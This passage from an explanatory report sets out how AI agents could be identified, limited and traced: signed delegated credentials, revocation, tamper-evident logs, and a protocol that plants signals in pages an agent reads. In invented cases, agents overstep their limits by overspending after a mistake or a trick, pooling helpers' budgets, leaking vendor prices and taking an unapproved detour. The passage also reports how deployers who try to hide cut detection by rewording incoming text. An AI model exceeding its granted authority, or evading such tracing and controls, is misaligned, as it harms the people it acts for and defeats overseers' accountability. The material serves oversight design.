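The toolmaker would have had an easier time if the purchasing agent had shown her website who it was working for. Organisations can build this identification into a system before they deploy it. If they don't, somebody has to trace the system from outside, with help from its model's supplier.

### Credentials that carry a person's authority

People already give software limited access to their accounts. When someone lets a scheduling app read her calendar, the calendar service gives the app a digital token that allows only that, often under a standard called OAuth. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and a related login standard to AI agents. An agent would carry a credential, a digitally signed file that lets anyone it deals with check that it is an AI agent,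 which person it acts for and what that person has allowed. If somebody edits the file to raise a spending limit, the signature no longer matches the file.

A limit is safer in a credential than in the agent's instructions. South and colleagues describe an agent that books a holiday. The user could type her card number and budget into the instructions, but the agent might overspend by mistake or because it was tricked. If the booking site stores the card and enforces the limit, the agent can't exceed it.

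The chain of credentials starts with a named person. Australian defence policy, for example, requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for every function that uses AI, and doesn't let accountability pass to a technology. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme called AULA, which would record that officer as the source of a system's authority. A register would tie each AI system to a legal person, and separate software would check each action against that person's written instructions before it happens. The software could allow, refuse or forward the action, or refer it to a human.

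Suppose the head of purchasing at the invented manufacturer is the person at the root. She gives the agent a credential to buy brake parts from certified vendors and arrange their transport, up to 10,000 dollars an order and 200,000 dollars a month. The agent gives its freight agent a credential to book transport for existing orders, up to 800 dollars a booking. The freight agent can't buy steel or give another agent permission to buy it.

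This example follows the rule in *Mandato* (2026) that a credential one agent issues to another is valid only if it adds no new permissions and keeps all the earlier conditions. If the first agent needed a person to confirm an action, so does the second. A vendor checking the freight agent's credential must verify every signature and every narrowing step back to the head of purchasing.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that existing systems can record who passed authority to whom without reducing that authority at any step. A complete record might therefore show that the freight agent had all the powers of the purchasing agent.

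Narrowing each credential doesn't limit total spending. If the purchasing agent creates 50 helpers and gives each a credential for 10,000 dollars, no helper has more power than the agent, but together they could spend 500,000 dollars in a month. To prevent this, *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving each payment against a shared limit and then issuing a single-use credential. It also proposes keeping the powers of employees and agents in one record, so a manager could see both.

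Actions that are harmless alone can do harm together. An agent allowed to read vendors' quotes and email vendors could send one vendor's price to a competitor. A system can prevent this only if it keeps a record of what the agent has already done.

Some permissions are too serious for one person to grant. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes delegation that is valid only if several people approve it, such as two out of three. An army could require such approval before anyone adds crewed aircraft to an air-defence battery's list of targets.

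### Ending a system's authority

Every credential should expire, and its issuer should be able to revoke it earlier. In AULA, revoking the purchasing agent's credential also invalidates the credentials of all the agents below it, whether or not they cooperate.

News of a revocation takes time to reach everyone, though. Suppose the credential is due to expire at 10:15, but the head of purchasing revokes it at 10:00. A vendor that hasn't heard may accept an order at 10:05. The manufacturer might still have to pay, because under common law a person who has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to someone who deals with it in good faith. Blycha and colleagues suggest agreeing with vendors beforehand that a recorded revocation counts as notice. A shorter expiry time also reduces the risk, but the agent then has to renew its credential more often.

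Revocation also has to deal with work already under way. In their survey of recent designs, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that a helper can keep working after the agent that started it has changed its plan. A system may also repeat an order because it received no confirmation that the first one went through. But if two departments share a freight agent, one department's revocation shouldn't stop the agent from working for the other.

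A system that has lost contact with its headquarters can't receive an order revoking its authority, so somebody has to decide in advance what it may do. Blycha and colleagues give the fictional example of a search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. The drone receives its mission limits before launch, and an onboard chip checks each manoeuvre against them without a radio link. Its authority ends when it reaches one of those limits, such as the end of the permitted period.

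The battery needs a more careful rule for when jamming cuts its link to headquarters but not its link to the model. Ending all its authority at once would let the enemy disarm it with a jammer, but changing nothing might let it keep firing at aircraft after a ceasefire. The army could let automatic fire against ballistic missiles continue for a few hours, but require the soldier's approval for every shot at an aircraft as soon as the link fails. Losing the link would then never allow the machine to do more on its own, unlike in the mission-command story, where a vehicle took an unapproved detour because its message hadn't got through.

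### A log that shows tampering

Each action should leave a record of the time, the request, the result and the chain of credentials. In a tamper-evident log, each entry also contains a short mathematical fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An organisation could still rewrite the whole log, so it should regularly give the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor.

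A tamper-evident log can't show an action that nobody recorded. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the software that writes AULA's records might forge or suppress them. A vendor's own record of the same purchase order would provide a check, but no counterparty keeps a record when the battery fires a missile.

This is how the whole scheme might work in the two invented cases:

| Part of the scheme | Air-defence battery | Purchasing system |
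|---|---|---|
| Person at the root | The theatre commander | The head of purchasing |
| First credential | Lets the battery commander use automatic mode against listed targets in one sector | Lets the agent buy brake parts from certified vendors and arrange transport |
| Narrower credential | Lets the AI system start engagements in the mode the battery commander chose | Lets the freight agent book transport for existing orders |
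| Expiry | At the end of each 12-hour watch | After 15 minutes, with renewal while the supervisor is on duty |
| Revocation | By either commander | By the head of purchasing or the supervisor |
| Log | The army keeps it and sends copies to a separate headquarters | The manufacturer keeps it and sends fingerprints to its auditor |
| Lost link | The soldier must approve shots at aircraft | The agent places no new orders |

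The scheme would have helped more with the faulty brake pads than with the airliner. If the credential had required a safety certificate, a payment system that checked for one would have found none and blocked the order. But the drafters would have had to include that requirement, and Blycha and colleagues accept that their scheme doesn't constrain anything the drafters leave out.

A check of the battery's credentials would not have stopped it from firing, because it had permission to shoot at bombers and misidentified the airliner as one. An inquiry could have used the log to find out who authorised automatic mode and which version of the model was running, but the log would not have helped the soldier see that the aircraft was an airliner.

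### Which parts exist already?

Companies have used digital signatures and OAuth tokens for years. Newer standards, the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools and Agent2Agent for connecting them to each other, can establish who is at each end of a connection, but Zhou and Zhang describe their permissions as coarse. For example, a token might let an agent into the purchasing system without limiting it to buying brake parts.

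Researchers have designed finer controls, but each depends on conditions that may not hold. Some work only if every action passes through a checkpoint, and others only if the original permission was right. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the unsolved problem is how to turn a task in ordinary language into a permission that a computer can enforce. For example, "Keep the factory supplied" doesn't specify vendors, amounts or dates. If a language model fills in those details, its mistakes can end up in a credential with a valid signature. South and colleagues propose that people review the resulting rules.

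A credential also doesn't prove that the same model is still running behind it. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose adding a fingerprint of the model and comparing the agent's behaviour with its earlier behaviour. They support their design with three mathematical proofs, which hold only under stated assumptions, such as that nobody can break the underlying cryptography.

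AULA is also mostly a design. Blycha and colleagues call its claims to prevent certain failures "design claims" that still need a formal specification, and they leave the detailed workings of the delegated credentials to a later paper. Simulations comparing AULA with ordinary controls are running on a supercomputer, but the team hasn't yet reported results. Nobody appears to have published a field trial of the entire chain, from a named officer or manager down to the last helper agent.

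### Tracing a system from outside

Careless or hostile deployers may not give their agents credentials at all. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues designed a protocol that matches what a victim can see with what a supplier has in its logs:

1. An authority, such as the police or a website's abuse team, places chosen signals in content that the agent will read, and notes when the agent reads them.
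2. The authority sends the signals and a narrow time window to each participating supplier.
3. Each supplier searches the sessions that were active in that window. The authority doesn't see other customers' sessions.
4. A supplier that finds matches lists the sessions and their accounts, and people then investigate.

The toolmaker's website host could add a made-up part number to her price list. When the purchasing agent reads the page at 14:03, it sends the number to the supplier's model along with the prices. The supplier then searches its logs from 14:02 to 14:04 for the number and finds the account that sent it.

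The authority often has to predict where the agent will go next. If it predicts wrongly, the agent never reads the signal and the search probably finds nothing. Text already on the page can also serve as a signal, as long as no other session was reading it at the time, so the toolmaker might not have to wait for another visit.

An exact code works well unless the deployer is trying to hide, in which case they can alter incoming text before the model sees it, which may destroy the code. For these deployers, the authority uses signals that survive rewording, such as the tone of a message or the purpose and layout of a web page. Each of these features appears in many sessions, so the authority secretly picks several from a longer list and looks for sessions that combine them.

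### How well does the tracing work?

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on three kinds of task. For conversations, they generated 200,000 artificial exchanges between an agent and a person. For web pages, they added signals to real pages from a public archive to simulate an agent collecting information. For hacking, they used 15 puzzles in which an agent attacked practice websites in an isolated environment.

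In the conversations and the puzzles, the search found every exact code that reached the model unaltered. On web pages, ordinary processing sometimes removed codes before the model saw them. When a language model first condensed the pages, the visible codes the paper reports still reached the model more than 60% of the time.

The signals based on meaning were less precise. With five signals per session, the selected settings gave these results:

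| Setting | Matches required | Marked sessions found | Unrelated sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking puzzles | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

These false-match rates are much higher than a simple calculation would give. Suppose each of the five signals occurs by chance in 10% of sessions, independently of the others. The probability that an unrelated session contains exactly four signals is then 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045, and the probability that it contains all five is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. A search requiring at least four matches would flag about 4.6 of every 10,000 unrelated sessions, and one requiring all five would flag about 0.1.

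The web test flagged about 1,060 of every 10,000, roughly 230 times as many. One reason may be that the signals occurred more than 10% of the time. In the hacking puzzles, an unrelated session triggered an average of 6.3 of the 28 detectors, or 22.5%. If each signal occurred independently at that rate, a four-match rule would flag about 1% of unrelated sessions, well below the measured 3.6%. Much of the remaining difference is probably because signals occur together. For example, a page that sells things is also likely to be laid out like a shop.

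Suppose 10,000 unrelated sessions are active when the purchasing agent reads the toolmaker's page. A search that requires four matches would probably find the right session, but it would also flag about 1,060 others. Requiring all five matches would cut the number of others to about 200, but it would also lower the chance of finding the right session to 86.3%.

The authority could also plant fresh signals and search again. If the errors in each round were independent, three rounds of four-match searches would leave about 12 unrelated sessions and find the right one 91% of the time. The errors probably aren't, because a session full of varied material is likely to match repeatedly. A match on meaning is therefore a lead to investigate, and a supplier shouldn't close an account because of one match.

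Stricter combinations can lower the false-match rate to about 0.2% for conversations and web pages, but they miss between a fifth and a quarter of the marked sessions. These figures come from controlled tests, not from a supplier's real traffic. In the web and hacking tests, the marked material was longer than the unmarked material, which may have made it easier to detect. The hacking test measured false matches on only 150 unmarked sessions, so each false match changed the rate by about 0.7 percentage points.

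When simulated deployers tried to avoid tracing, general rewording reduced detection in conversations to 83% but made little difference on web pages or in the puzzles. Deployers who knew the full list of possible signals reduced detection to 19% in conversations, 71% in the puzzles and 94% on web pages. With nine signals instead of five, detection in conversations stayed at 85% even against these deployers.

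Evasion also made the agents worse at their work. Some lost names and numbers from the messages they received, and others solved fewer puzzles. But Chocron and colleagues measured these effects with different numbers of signals, so the results don't show how much performance a deployer would lose by cutting detection to 19%. The protocol is most convincing for accidents, where the deployer has no reason to interfere and an exact code is enough.

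### Ships, aircraft and drones

Governments have long required identifying marks and registration for machines that travel far from their owners. A public register of AI agents could borrow from these schemes.

| Machine | Identifier | Who can find the owner | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | A flag and, on larger ships, a permanent number | The country whose flag it flies | Owners can choose a lenient country or use a shell company |
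| Civil aircraft | Nationality and registration marks | The national register, which is public in some countries | A trust can hold the title for somebody else |
| Small drone in the United States | A Remote ID radio broadcast | The aviation authority, which can share the name with police | The operator can switch it off |
| AI agent, as proposed | A signed credential or register entry | The register, or the parties that the agent deals with | A deployer can run an agent without one |

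A large ship keeps its identification number when it changes its name, flag or owner. An AI agent's identifier should likewise stay the same when the deployer changes accounts or suppliers. Otherwise, the deployer could escape a bad history by opening a new account. Unlike a ship, an agent can copy itself in seconds, so AULA would give each copy its own entry under the agent that created it. This would keep every copy linked to the responsible person.

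Remote ID for drones is a useful model for tying a system to its owner while protecting the owner's privacy. Under American rules, most drones that require registration must broadcast an identifier, their position and the position of the controls or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with suitable equipment can receive this, but only the authorities can match the identifier to the owner's name. Similarly, a purchasing agent could give the toolmaker's website a number that can be matched to the manufacturer's name only after a complaint.

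Registers work partly because people can act against unregistered machines. At sea, a warship may board a vessel that has no nationality. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is to refuse to deal with unregistered ones. Blycha and colleagues want banks, airlines and other companies to do this, and report that some banks already block other companies' agents from customer accounts because the banks can't tell what the customer authorised. Such refusals give deployers of ordinary commercial agents a reason to register, but wouldn't stop agents from breaking into systems.

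### Official standards for agent identity

Official standards are still at an early stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and took comments on it until 2 April. The paper consists largely of questions, including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or an organisation, and how to issue and revoke its keys.

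The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session on the results. The session also mentions plans for a demonstration project. In mid-November, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments". (The agency now writes SI, for "Super Intelligence", instead of AI.) NIST had published a summary of the responses but had not yet drafted a project description. Companies therefore have no finished NIST guide to follow, and a demonstration project wouldn't by itself oblige them to identify their agents.

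Payment companies are moving faster because they need to know who will pay. *Provable Authority* mentions a Google protocol that records a user's permission as a signed mandate, and one from Visa that lets merchants check an agent's identity. These would help a vendor that receives an order from the purchasing agent, but not the toolmaker, because no purchase was involved when its website crashed.

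### What neither credentials nor tracing can do

Neither method reaches a deployer who runs an open-weight model privately. In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). An attacker who avoids the suppliers may therefore lose fairly little capability.

The tracing protocol also depends on honest suppliers. Chocron and colleagues assume that a supplier searches its logs faithfully and doesn't collude with the deployer. A foreign supplier might ignore the request, or its government might forbid it to answer. If every supplier reports no match, the authority can't tell whether one of them lied, the signal got lost or the agent ran on private hardware. A state could also enter false names in its own register, and other countries would have few ways to check them.

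Tracing could also become a surveillance tool. A government could plant a signal on a dissident's website and ask suppliers which accounts had read the page. Chocron and colleagues propose that suppliers answer only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many they accept and record each one for audit. These safeguards protect people only where the law restrains the government. Tracing also requires suppliers to keep customers' sessions long enough to search them, so deleting logs quickly to protect privacy makes tracing impossible.

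Armies can't use public identifiers the way companies can, because a battery that broadcast its identity would help the enemy find it. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each military system anonymously under the defence department, with the responsible officer's name in its records. Military investigators could then find out who approved automatic mode, but the families of the airliner's passengers would depend on what the army chose to release.

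Even a successful trace identifies only an account, which may be stolen or, like the purchasing agent's, belong to a contractor. Investigators still have to find out who configured the agent, who could stop it and who knew about the problem.

A credential that names a person comes closer, but it doesn't prove that the person controls the system. In AULA, the record shows who approved an action, but Blycha and colleagues accept that it can't ensure that the person thought about it. A company could name a junior employee, which would create the kind of moral crumple zone that Elish describes. Before accepting a name, whoever runs the register should check that the person can change the system's limits and stop it. If only the consultancy can change the purchasing agent's instructions, naming the head of purchasing would send investigators to someone who couldn't have fixed the fault.
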